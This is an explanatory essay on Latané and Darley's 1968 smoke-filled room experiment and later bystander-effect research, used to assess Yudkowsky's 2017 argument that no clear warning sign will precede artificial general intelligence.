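# The Smoke-Filled Room Experiment and the Claim That AGI Has No Fire Alarm

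## The 1968 smoke experiment: design, results and the authors' explanation

Bibb Latané of Columbia University and John Darley of New York University published the smoke-filled room experiment, a social psychology study, in 1968. Most students who sat alone in a room filling with smoke went to report it, but few did when the people beside them took no notice. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the experiment to argue that no event before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives will make it socially safe for everyone to act on the danger. AGI is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, and researchers have no agreed test for it.

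Two other terms recur in the debate, informational influence and diffusion of responsibility. Suppose three strangers are filling in forms when smoke starts to come through a vent. If one of them sees the other two still writing and concludes that the smoke is probably harmless, that is informational influence, because he has taken their behaviour as evidence and changed his belief. Diffusion of responsibility doesn't change what a person believes about the smoke. He may think there is a fire and still feel less obliged to get up, because either of the others could go.

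In pluralistic ignorance, all three strangers are worried but hide it, and each sees the others looking calm and wrongly concludes that he alone is worried. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, stresses that a single person cannot be in this state, because it is a mistake that group members share about one another.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The three strangers can all see the smoke without it being common knowledge that the smoke is a reason to leave the room. According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm creates that common knowledge, because each person who hears it knows that the others hear it too and will not think it foolish to walk out.

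### The Genovese murder and the seizure study

Latané and Darley came to study bystanders through the murder of Kitty Genovese, whom Winston Moseley killed in Queens, New York, on 13 March 1964. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that 38 citizens had watched for more than half an hour while he attacked her three times, and that nobody telephoned the police during the assault. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) retold the story in much the same way. It listed the explanations that preachers, professors and commentators had offered, including moral decay, alienation and the dehumanising effect of cities. Darley and Latané suspected that each witness had held back partly because he knew that others were watching.

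The newspaper had much of the story wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, went back to the trial records and found no evidence of 38 eyewitnesses. Five residents of the overlooking apartments testified. Three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none reported seeing a stabbing. One, who then went back to bed, said the pair were standing close together, "not fighting or anything". Another shouted at Moseley and scared him off, after which Genovese got up and walked round the corner of the building. The second and final attack took place in a stairwell that none of the trial witnesses could see. Some residents have since said their households called the police after the first attack, though they were recalling it decades later.

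The *Times* conceded in its 2016 obituary of Moseley that its article had "grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived". The journalism institute Poynter (2016) quoted this admission but complained that the obituary's opening sentence still repeated the myth. Manning and colleagues separate the story from the experiments it prompted, which do not depend on it. The corrected story arguably fits the smoke experiment better than the original did, because part of the neighbours' difficulty was telling what was going on. According to the obituary, many of them thought they had heard lovers or drunks quarrelling.

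In the seizure study, which was published earlier in 1968 than the smoke experiment, Darley and Latané put New York University students in separate rooms, supposedly to discuss personal problems at college anonymously over an intercom. The other participants each student heard were all recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and, on the next turn, began to stammer, choke and beg for help, until the line went dead about two minutes later. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not consult anyone or find out what the other listeners were doing.

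Before the line went dead, 85% of the students who believed nobody else was listening reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. Within six minutes, all of the students in the first group had reported it, but only 62% of those in the last. Students' scores for alienation, authoritarianism and social responsibility did not predict whether they would help. Many of those who did not report the seizure had trembling hands and sweating palms and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent.

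Darley and Latané explained the result chiefly by diffusion of responsibility. A lone listener bears all the responsibility for helping and all the blame for not helping, while one of five listeners shares both and may also assume that someone else has already acted. They also noted that the design was limited because the students could not observe each other's reactions. This made the experiment similar to an emergency in which walls separate the witnesses, but unlike a fire, where people can watch each other.

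### Procedure

The smoke experiment put the witnesses in the same room. For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 1968), Latané and Darley invited male Columbia students to an interview about life at an urban university. On arrival, each student went to a waiting room to fill in a questionnaire. Once he had completed two pages, the experimenters began to blow artificial smoke, made of finely divided titanium dioxide, through a small vent in the wall. The smoke kept coming in irregular puffs, and by the end it obscured the view across the room. The experimenters watched through a one-way window and stopped the trial when someone left to report the smoke, or six minutes after a participant had first noticed it.

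Twenty-four students faced the smoke alone. Ten others each sat with two confederates, people who posed as participants but followed the experimenters' instructions. The confederates looked up at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their questionnaires. If the student asked them about it, they said "I dunno" and carried on writing. The experimenters also ran eight groups of three real participants.

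Using confederates kept the other people's behaviour constant, so the experimenters knew exactly what each student saw. But the two confederates were strangers under orders to ignore the smoke, and the result could have been a product of that artificial situation. The groups of three real participants showed whether ordinary people would mislead one another with the same calm when nobody had told them to.

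### Results

A student alone would typically look up, hesitate, walk over to the vent, sniff the smoke or wave a hand through it, and then go out and tell someone, without any sign of panic. Half of the students who were alone reported the smoke within two minutes of noticing it. Nine out of ten students who sat with the confederates stayed for the full six minutes. They coughed, rubbed their eyes, waved the fumes away or opened the window, and kept working on the questionnaire.

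| Condition | Reported the smoke | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 18 of 24 people | 75% | 53% to 90% |
| With two passive confederates | 1 of 10 people | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| Three real participants | 3 of 8 groups | 38% | 9% to 76% |

The last column gives exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals calculated from the counts. They are very wide because there were only 42 trials in all. The difference between the students who were alone and those who sat with confederates is still too large to attribute to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.0015).

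The groups of three need more care, because a group has three chances to produce a report and a lone student has one. If each person reports with probability *p*, and the three act independently, then the chance that nobody reports is (1 − *p*)³. For a group of *n* people, the chance that at least one reports is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If company had made no difference, 98% of groups of three (1 − 0.25³) should have contained someone who reported it. Only three of the eight groups did, and just one person across all eight reported the smoke within the first four minutes. The gap remains after allowing for the small samples. Even if the true rate for students alone were 53%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the same calculation would predict reports from 90% of groups, well above the 76% at the top of the interval for the groups.

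Latané and Darley also applied the formula to the rate from the confederate condition. With *p* = 0.10 it gives 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, which does not differ significantly from the 38% they observed. This suggests that real strangers inhibited one another about as much as the confederates had inhibited the lone student. The evidence is weak, because eight groups were too few to distinguish a strong effect from a moderate one. The interval for the confederate condition also runs from almost 0% to 45%, so the predicted rate for a group could be anywhere from 1% to 83%.

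Darley and Latané give the same formula in the seizure paper, and their figures imply that the victim had about an 85% chance of getting help before the line went dead, whether one, two or five people were listening. Each listener in a larger group was less likely to act, but having more listeners nearly made up for it. In the smoke experiment, groups of three reported the smoke less often than people who were alone (38% against 75%). That difference would make sense if watching calm people inhibits action more than just knowing that others are present, but with only eight groups it could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.09).

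Students also took longer to notice the smoke when others were in the room. The median student noticed it in under 5 seconds when alone and after 20 seconds when with others. Latané and Darley thought that students who were alone looked around freely, while those with others politely kept their eyes on their papers to avoid seeming to stare. This delay cannot explain the main result, because the six minutes began only once a participant had noticed the smoke.

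### The interviews and the authors' explanation

Afterwards the experimenters asked the students what they had been thinking. Those who had reported the smoke were mostly unsure that there was a fire, but had thought something was wrong and worth checking. Those who had stayed were also unsure, but said they had decided it was not a fire. Some took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, some for smog that the experimenters had piped in to simulate city life, and two students from different groups suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all of them denied that the other people had influenced them.

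That denial is hard to accept, given how much the rate of reporting depended on who else was in the room. The students in the seizure study also said that the other listeners had not affected what they did, although students who believed others were listening reported the seizure less often. If the students were wrong about this, the rest of their testimony is harder to trust. Latané and Darley accepted that the students had concluded there was no fire, but rejected their account of how they reached that conclusion. This may well be right, since a person can know what he thinks without knowing why he thinks it. But a student who had sat in thick smoke for six minutes had an obvious motive to tell the interviewer that he had judged it harmless at the time.

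Latané and Darley proposed an explanation with two parts. An emergency usually starts out ambiguous, so a person who can't tell whether he is in one looks at how other people are reacting. If they seem calm, he takes that as evidence that nothing is wrong. But he also tries to look calm himself while he makes up his mind, because he doesn't want to be seen panicking over nothing. In a passage from their 1970 book that Miller quotes, they describe a bystander who keeps up "a calm demeanor, an unruffled front" until he has decided what to do. When several such people are together, each is reassured by the calm that the others are feigning.

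The confederate condition tests only the claim that people read calm as evidence, because the confederates had no doubts to hide. Pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense could arise only in the groups of three real subjects, and even there it may not have lasted. If the students told the truth in the interviews, they hid their worries at first, but the calm around them eventually convinced them that there was no danger, so they came to share a mistaken belief. Yudkowsky's retelling instead emphasizes the reluctance to look foolish.

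Miller reviews two explanations for why people who know they are only acting calm assume that everyone else really is calm. First, people overestimate how plainly their feelings show, so a worried bystander believes that he looks more worried than his neighbours do. Second, people tend to think that embarrassment affects their own behaviour more than other people's. In a 1987 study by Miller and Cathy McFarland, participants who did not understand an assignment admitted that fear of embarrassment had kept them from asking the experimenter about it, but they supposed that the others had not asked because they understood it.

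Latané and Darley considered rival explanations. Company might have made the students less afraid, as earlier research by the psychologist Stanley Schachter had suggested it can. Or the students might have hidden their fear, each waiting for another to crack first, as in a game of "Chicken"; young men in particular might care about seeming brave. Latané and Darley rejected both ideas because the students had told interviewers that there was no fire, not that the fire didn't frighten them or that they were willing to sit it out. This is a rather weak argument against the "Chicken" explanation, because a man who hides his fear from two strangers may also hide it from an interviewer.

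Latané and Darley had a better argument against diffusion of responsibility, their own explanation of the seizure study. The smoke threatened the student himself, and it is hard to see how other people's presence could dilute his responsibility for saving his own life. The layout of the room also counts against this explanation. A listener on the intercom in the seizure study could assume that somebody had probably gone for help already, but a student in the waiting room could see that nobody had. He might still have felt that telling the staff was no more his job than anyone else's. The design did not exclude this possibility, which affects how to read the later experiments with passive bystanders.

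## Later experiments on passive bystanders and fire alarms, 1969 to 2026

### Replications and the size of the effect

Nobody appears to have published a preregistered rerun of the smoke-filled room experiment, with the design and analysis registered before data collection. Television programmes have restaged it, but only as demonstrations, which give no usable estimate of how often people remain in the room. *Bystander Effect*, Barleben and O'Mahony's textbook chapter on the research since 1968, mentions only conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different emergency.

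The experiment is difficult to rerun directly with students who have read about faked emergencies. Psych Web's *Bystander Apathy*, a teaching page, recounts a case from the 1980s in which a participant had a real seizure during an experiment. Only one of the others present, a lifeguard, helped quickly. The rest suspected it was part of the study.

Latané and Judith Rodin published the closest early follow-up, *A Lady in Distress*, in 1969. A young woman posing as a market researcher gave male Columbia students a questionnaire and went into the next office, behind a folding curtain. A tape recording then played a crash, a scream and her moans that she had hurt her foot and couldn't move it. Of the students who were alone, 70% did something to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a passive confederate. At least one person helped in 40% of pairs of strangers and 70% of pairs of friends.

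The pairs need the same correction as the groups of three in the smoke experiment. If company had made no difference, 91% of pairs (1 − 0.3²) would have contained a helper. The actual results correspond to a 23% chance of helping for each stranger and a 45% chance for each friend. So friends inhibited each other too, though less than strangers did. Friends may read each other's faces more easily, or may worry less about looking foolish.

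Latané and Darley also staged beer thefts in a liquor store while the clerk was in the back room. Customers who were alone reported the theft to the clerk 65% of the time. When two customers were present, at least one reported it 56% of the time. If the two had acted independently, each with a 65% chance of reporting, the clerk would have been told 88% of the time. The 56% rate implies that each customer's own chance of reporting fell to about 34%. Psych Web calls the effect much smaller than the laboratory ones, but it compares the pair's 56% with the single customer's 65% rather than with 88%.

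By 1981 Latané and Steve Nida had reviewed 56 comparisons between people who were alone and people in groups. According to Barleben and O'Mahony, people who were alone helped more often in 48 of the comparisons, and overall about 75% of them helped, compared with under 53% of people in groups. A later correction to the review's arithmetic changed what it implied for victims. A victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person when the bystanders knew of each other but could not see each other. Adding bystanders did not change the victim's chances if they could all see each other.

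*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effect sizes from five decades of research, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, people helped less when others were present (Hedges' g = −0.35). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples.

A reporting rate has no obvious standard deviation, so researchers often convert it to g using the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of reporting were 18 to 6, or 3, for students alone with the smoke and 1 to 9 for those with confederates. Dividing the second by the first gives 1/27, and multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by √3/π (about 0.55) gives a g of roughly −1.8. Fischer and colleagues found a far smaller average effect, which would lower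 a reporting rate of 75% only to about 61%.

Much of the gap arises because the two figures cover different situations. The 10% in the smoke experiment comes from the condition with passive confederates, and Fischer and colleagues found a stronger effect with passive confederates than with real bystanders. Their average also includes bystanders who knew each other and emergencies that were plainly dangerous, both of which weakened the effect. They used a fixed-effects model, which assumes that every study measures the same underlying effect. That is hard to believe of studies this varied, so −0.35 is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular room.

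Most of this literature is also about rescuing someone else, whereas the participants in the smoke experiment were themselves at risk. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*, a virtual reality study, quotes the meta-analysis's definition of an emergency as a situation "where a victim faced immediate danger".

Fischer and colleagues attribute the weaker effect in dangerous emergencies to how quickly people recognise them. When danger is obvious, people have less need to read other people's faces, and they find the emergency more upsetting to ignore. Clarity matters even when people are alone. In one staged accident, 81% of college students helped an injured workman who called out for help, but only 29% helped when he groaned without calling.

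Peter Fischer had earlier tested the effect of danger directly, in an experiment described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. His team told 86 participants that they would watch strangers flirting in the next room over a live video link. The video was a recording in which the man harassed and then attacked the woman. When the man looked slight and harmless, 50% of the participants who were alone tried to help her, compared with 6% of those with a passive bystander. When he looked strong and menacing, the figures were 44% and 40%. Each condition had only about twenty people, so the true difference for the menacing man could be around 30 percentage points, but the contrast with the results for the harmless-looking man is still hard to dismiss.

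Security cameras provide the most encouraging evidence about real emergencies. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present. The study tested whether a larger number of potential helpers makes up for each one's lower willingness to help, although some commentators took it as a refutation of the bystander effect. If sixteen people watch a fight and each has only a 14% chance of stepping in, somebody will do so 91% of the time. The footage cannot show what any bystander would have done alone, and a street fight is much less ambiguous than smoke from a vent.

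Recent studies that ask people to imagine an emergency find weaker and less consistent effects. In *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (2026), respondents were more likely to say they would call the police or help the victim if they were the only witness. The number of witnesses did not affect whether they said they would confront the harasser or ask other people for help. These stated intentions may not match what people would actually do, since the students in the 1968 experiment were poor judges of how the presence of others affected them.

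### Experiments that separate the explanations

In most of these studies, a passive companion's calm is evidence that nothing is wrong, but he is also someone else who could act and someone who would see any foolish mistake. Ross and Braband tried to separate these influences in 1973 by giving some participants a blind companion. When odourless smoke entered the room, he could not have noticed it, so his calm was not evidence of safety, and participants responded much as people did when alone. When the emergency was a cry from outside, which he could hear, his failure to react made them less likely to respond, as a sighted companion's did.

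This is what one would expect if people treat calm as evidence and change their own belief. It also counts against embarrassment as the only explanation, since the blind man could not see the participant's face in either emergency. Diffusion of responsibility is harder to rule out. The blind man could not be expected to report smoke he could not know about, so all the responsibility fell on the participant, who might even have felt responsible for getting him out. Both men could have responded to the cry, so diffusion would also predict less helping in that emergency.

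Darley, Teger and Lewis (1973), in *Do Groups Always Inhibit Individuals' Responses to Potential Emergencies?*, varied what people in pairs could see by seating them either face to face or back to back. Participants worked on a drawing task, alone or in pairs, until they heard a workman have an accident in the next room. Somebody responded in 90% of cases when the participant was alone, 80% when pairs sat face to face and 20% when they sat back to back.

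Both seating arrangements included another potential helper, so diffusion of responsibility alone cannot explain a gap of 60 points. People sitting face to face could also see each other startle. A startle is involuntary and comes before anyone can compose a calm expression, so each person learned that the other was alarmed too. Most of the inhibition disappeared, but some remained, because face-to-face pairs responded less often than the 99% expected from two independent people who each respond 90% of the time.

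This experiment is the best fit to pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, because both members of each pair were real participants and they responded more often when they could see each other's true reactions. But the response rates alone can't show that pluralistic ignorance caused the inaction. Two people sitting back to back might each have stayed worried while assuming that the other was not, which is pluralistic ignorance. Or the silence might have persuaded both that the noise was nothing serious, in which case each had changed his mind and was right about what the other now thought. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask people during the emergency what they believe and what they think their companion believes.

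The presence of other witnesses can affect both how serious an incident seems and how responsible a bystander seems. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* (2024), about 1,560 people in Spain read a scenario in which a man was violent towards his partner and they were either the only witness or one of several. Those with fellow witnesses rated the violence as slightly less severe and the bystander as slightly less responsible, both by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The two groups did not reliably differ in whether they said they would help the victim or call the police. The difference in severity ratings is the more surprising result, because it suggests that merely knowing others are there can make an incident seem less serious.

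A different line of work treats holding back as a calculation. In the volunteer's dilemma, a problem from game theory, one person's help is enough, and everyone would prefer that somebody else provide it. Suppose that helping costs *c*, and that each bystander suffers a larger loss *L* if nobody helps. With *N* bystanders who each hold back with probability *q*, a person who holds back suffers the loss only if the other *N* − 1 hold back as well. His expected loss is therefore *Lq*^(*N* − 1). At equilibrium this equals the cost of helping, which gives

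*q* = (*c*/*L*)^(1/(*N* − 1)).

If helping is a quarter as bad for each bystander as having nobody help, each of two bystanders helps with probability 75%, and each of five with probability 29%. The chance that nobody helps rises from 6% to 18%. An article in the magazine Behavioral Scientist describes the classic bystander effect as simply what happens when rational people play this game. The formula correctly predicts that each person is less likely to help in a larger group, but it also predicts that victims do worse in larger groups. Victims did no worse in larger groups in the seizure study, and they did better in the security footage.

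The calculation depends on what each person thinks the others know. In *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect*, Thomas and colleagues (2016) asked people in groups of two or five whether they would help a fictional person who needed at least one volunteer, and varied what they knew about each other's knowledge. Someone who believes he alone knows has to act. If he learns that a second person knows too, and that she thinks she is the only one, he can leave it to her. Willingness to help alternately rose and fell with each added layer of knowledge, as this reasoning predicts. When the need for help was common knowledge, the ordinary bystander effect returned, and people in larger groups were less willing to volunteer.

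Nobody in that experiment was mistaken about whether help was needed, so the result fits neither pluralistic ignorance nor a changed belief about the danger. Diffusion of responsibility is a closer fit, though Thomas and colleagues argue that people reason strategically about who else will act and do not merely feel less responsible. This explanation fits the seizure study well but the smoke experiment less well, because the objections to diffusion of responsibility there also apply to it.

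Common knowledge can discourage a person from acting in the volunteer's dilemma, but it encourages people to act when they need to act together. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes earlier experiments based on the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch large prey only if both turn up. Participants were more willing to take that risk when a public smoke signal announced the prey than when the hunters learned of it through a chain of private messages.

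In their own experiments, De Freitas and colleagues asked how people recognise common knowledge, since nobody can think through an endless series of "she knows that he knows". They gave participants stories in which, for example, two neighbours saw a car crash in each other's presence, or one of them learned privately that the other had seen it. When the neighbours had seen the crash in each other's presence, 63% of participants judged that beliefs about each other's beliefs were justified to any depth, compared with 23% when one had learned privately. People seem to use a shortcut, treating whatever happens in plain view of everyone as common knowledge. By that standard, the smoke in the 1968 waiting room was already common knowledge, but it was still uncertain whether the smoke meant danger.

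### Responses to fire alarms

A fire alarm is meant to remove uncertainty about whether there is a fire, but in real buildings it often fails to. Guylène Proulx, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, set out the reasons in *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms* (2000). Some people do not hear the alarm or do not recognise it. Others have heard so many false alarms that they no longer believe it. These problems can affect someone who is alone, so evidence that people ignore alarms does not by itself show that they are influencing one another.

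In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) tested how a companion influences a person's response to a fire alarm. They recruited 150 people at Brown University for what was supposedly a study of visual attention and head movement. Each participant stood before a screen and judged whether pairs of pictures matched. Ten minutes into the task, a fire alarm with a siren and flashing lights went off above the door. Some participants were alone. Others had a confederate beside them who looked at the alarm and either carried on with the task or walked out.

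Half of the participants did this in the real laboratory. The other half wore a headset and did it in a virtual copy of the laboratory, with a computer-generated companion. The numbers who went to the exit were as follows.

| Condition | Real room | Virtual room |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 17 of 25 (68%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| With a passive companion | 3 of 25 (12%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| With a companion who left | 23 of 25 (92%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

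The real-room figures for people alone and with a passive companion are very close to the 75% and 10% in the smoke experiment, even though this study used one confederate instead of two, included both men and women, and used a purpose-built alarm as the signal. This makes it a good conceptual replication, with a larger sample for the most important comparison. In the virtual room, a passive companion made much less difference. Participants there had less reason to take the alarm seriously, since 68% of them thought it was part of the experiment, compared with 20% in the real room.

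Kinateder and Warren report that the odds of leaving were ninety times higher with an active companion than with a passive one. Calculated from the real-room counts without rounding, the figure is about 84. Such figures are easy to misread because odds grow very quickly as a probability approaches 100%. People with an active companion were just under eight times as likely to leave (92% against 12%).

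As with the smoke, diffusion of responsibility and the volunteer's dilemma explain little here, because nobody can evacuate on another person's behalf. The two main remaining explanations are that the companion's calm persuaded participants the alarm was false, and that participants thought it could be real but felt awkward about walking out.

Participants' ratings slightly favour awkwardness over changed beliefs about the danger as the reason people stayed. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants rated how much risk they had felt during the alarm. The ratings did not differ reliably between those who were alone, with a passive companion or with an active one, and they did not help to predict who left. If passive companions had kept people in the room by making them believe there was less danger, the people beside them should have reported feeling less risk. But the difference between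 conditions was fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.08), and participants gave their ratings only after the episode, so it is still unclear why people stayed.

The alarm was also very public, since both people heard it and the participant could see the confederate look up at it. Yet in the real room, 22 of 25 participants stayed when the confederate returned to the task. The alarm apparently did not give them the social assurance that Yudkowsky expects from a fire alarm.

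People who were alone did not respond quickly either. Eight of the 25 in the real room never left, and those who did took 26 seconds on average to start moving. A companion who walked out seems to have helped, raising the share who left from 68% to 92%. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for that of a passive companion. It was barely significant at the usual threshold in Kinateder and Warren's regression, and Fisher's exact test on the real-room counts gives p ≈ 0.07.

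## Yudkowsky's 2017 argument that AGI will have no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. He wrote *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in answer to people who wanted to delay alignment work because they thought AGI was too far away for anyone to do anything useful yet. Yudkowsky replied that they were in effect waiting for some unspecified event to tell everyone AGI is near, and that no such event will come. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that people who won't act while they feel uncertain will, at best, act too late to help much.

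Part of Yudkowsky's objection to waiting is unrelated to alarms. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers spot an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. People would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who believed there was nothing to do yet should at least have a schedule of what to do later and when to begin. He suspects that most people who want to wait have no schedule and have never spent two hours looking for something useful to do now.

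### Evidence and embarrassment

Yudkowsky starts by observing that smoke seeping under a door is a better sign of fire than a ringing alarm. He can't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was actually a fire. Yet he thinks people readily walk out when an alarm rings and hesitate when they see smoke. If they hesitated because a fire seemed too unlikely to be worth the trouble, an alarm ought to make them hesitate even more. He concludes that they hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that an alarm removes this fear by creating common knowledge.

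An example with invented numbers, not Yudkowsky's, shows how this could work. Suppose that staying in a burning building does a person 1,000 units of harm, leaving does 1, and the embarrassment of leaving in front of others adds 100. If smoke means a 5% chance of fire, the expected harm of staying is 50. A person who is alone leaves, because leaving does only 1 unit of harm, but a person with others stays, because leaving does 101. Now suppose an alarm means only a 1% chance of fire but removes the embarrassment. The expected harm of staying is 10 and the harm of leaving is 1, so everyone leaves, although fire is only a fifth as likely.

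In general, if a fire has probability *p* and costs *L*, leaving costs *c* and embarrassment costs *e*, a person leaves when

*p* > (*c* + *e*)/*L*.

The alarm lowers this threshold from 10.1% to 0.1%. But people would leave without an alarm if the smoke meant a 15% chance of fire, because the expected loss from staying would then be 150. So Yudkowsky has to show both that people fear embarrassment and that the evidence about AGI will stay too disputable to overcome that fear. Most of the essay is about the second claim.

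Other people's calm could also affect *p* instead of *e*. If two unworried companions convince someone that the chance of fire is only 0.05%, his expected loss is 0.5 from staying and 1 from leaving, so he stays, and embarrassment plays no part in his decision. This is informational influence, and to an observer it looks the same as fear of embarrassment. The difference matters because someone who fears embarrassment needs reassurance that leaving is acceptable, but better evidence is needed to move someone who believes fire is unlikely.

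Yudkowsky suggests a way for readers to find out which of these is holding them back. Readers who give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and feel too unsure to act, can imagine that everyone on Earth gives it the same 50% chance and agrees on the right policy response. If acting feels very different in that scenario, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back. In the terms of the example, the exercise keeps *p* fixed and sets *e* to zero.

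The exercise can change more than embarrassment, though. A company that stops training AI models loses ground to its competitors unless they stop too. Its managers might feel differently about stopping if every company did it, simply because stopping would then work better. The exercise is more convincing for things one person can usefully do alone, such as the alignment research that Yudkowsky wanted his readers to begin.

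### Accuracy about the 1968 experiment

Yudkowsky correctly states the reporting rates for all three conditions of the smoke experiment. He says he would not expect the result to fail to replicate, but adds that everything in psychology now needs a "maybe-not marker".

He gets two details wrong. The smoke came through a vent in the wall, not from under a door. Yudkowsky's 2009 blog post *Bystander Apathy* also mentions a door. It cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* describes smoke seeping under a door, so Yudkowsky probably took the detail from him. The mistake makes the students look slightly more foolish than they were. Smoke from under a door suggests a fire in the next room, but a vent could plausibly be letting in steam from the air conditioning, as some of the students thought.

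The essay also says the smoke was thick enough to make the groups of three cough, but Latané and Darley reported the coughing among students who sat with confederates.

Yudkowsky's account differs more seriously from the students' own on why people stayed. The students told interviewers they had decided there was no fire, whereas Yudkowsky says people worry about what others believe. He could reply that the students misread their own feelings, as he argues people do. He gives the example of a sports fan who loudly declares that the local team will win but backs down when offered a bet, having confused the thrill of saying it with expecting it. A student might likewise have mistaken a fear of looking foolish for doubt about the fire.

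Latané and Darley also distrusted part of what the students said, so the reply is reasonable. But if the students could not tell why they stayed, their interviews can't be evidence that embarrassment kept them there either, and the reporting rates fit both explanations. Yudkowsky's comparison with fire alarms assumes that people have "no trouble" reacting to alarms, but researchers have found otherwise in real buildings.

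Yudkowsky was less sure of the explanation in 2009. In a post that year, he named diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance as the two main causes of bystander inaction, and said only that nervousness about acting in public "may also play a role". By 2017 he had made embarrassment the main cause. He says he has read a number of replications and variations, but does not name one that separates embarrassment from a changed belief about the danger.

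### Surprise in the history of technology

Yudkowsky uses historical examples to argue that AGI could be close without people agreeing that it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People further from the work were even more surprised, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

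According to Yudkowsky, the newspapers of the time show that people did not know which developments were signs that these inventions were coming, though the signs seem obvious in hindsight. He thinks a forecast of "fifty years" often means only that the speaker can't see how to build the invention, and that not seeing how feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

Aird (2020) examined these cases, which the philosopher Toby Ord also uses in *The Precipice*, in *Failures in technology forecasting?*. The evidence for Wright's remark is a 1908 speech in which he said he had made it seven years earlier. He may have invented or misremembered it, or said it in a moment of frustration. Even if he meant it, he said it privately, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts publish.

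Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what that meant, said ten per cent. This may not have been a mistake, since a good forecaster should expect one in ten such possibilities to come true. The point counts more against Ord, who gives the number only in a footnote, than against Yudkowsky, who gives the same estimate by describing Fermi as 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible.

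Aird's broader objection is that the sample is biased. A person searching for failed forecasts could find a few striking ones whether experts were usually right or usually wrong. He also points out that governments developed nuclear weapons in secret, while AI research in 2020 was fairly open.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in a comment on the post that AI research might no longer be open by the time the crucial advances began. He added that hand-picked examples are still informative if they come from a short list. If flight and nuclear weapons are among the hundred most important technologies, at least 2% of those technologies took almost everyone by surprise. He allowed that outsiders might see AGI coming by extrapolating trends if progress towards it is gradual.

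The argument against waiting still holds despite these criticisms. It requires only a real possibility that AGI will arrive with little warning, and Hiroshima is enough to show that possibility even if the Wright story is false. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who heard Fermi's estimate, objected that ten per cent is not remote if it is your chance of dying. But Yudkowsky also claims that the history of technology has not "usually played out" with unmistakable early signs, and a few hand-picked cases can't show what is usual. His prediction that there will be no alarm must therefore rest mainly on his other arguments. Aird found the prediction plausible and thought it an important insight.

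One of those arguments is that a technology arrives when the best-informed people can build it, so its timing depends on their knowledge rather than the field's average. Three months before the first nuclear reactor ran, Fermi could see how to build one, but physicists outside the project probably still thought it was decades away. Likewise, if most AI researchers don't know how to build AGI, that is only weak evidence that the leading project doesn't.

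Researchers also said that AGI must be distant because even their current work was so hard. Yudkowsky answers that future researchers will not be using today's tools. He asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go before a single computer science graduate with today's tools could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks at the time. The most common answer was five years. He adds that companies pay their best engineers to do things that are still difficult, so their work will feel difficult however close AGI is. He compares this to Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, when physicists had to split them by laborious bombardment.

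### Forecasts without models

Yudkowsky doubts that most confident statements about AGI timelines, long or short, come from any model of how the field will progress. He recalls a conference panel at which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. They suggested a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later there was a breakthrough on Winograd schemas, though it did not reach 80%.

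Yudkowsky argues that somebody who can rule out AGI for decades should readily be able to make easier predictions about the next two years, though he does not claim that the panellists' answers were wrong. This is a fair challenge to such confidence, but a slow trend is sometimes easier to forecast than the date of a particular feat, so a person who hesitates over the two-year question may still have a model.

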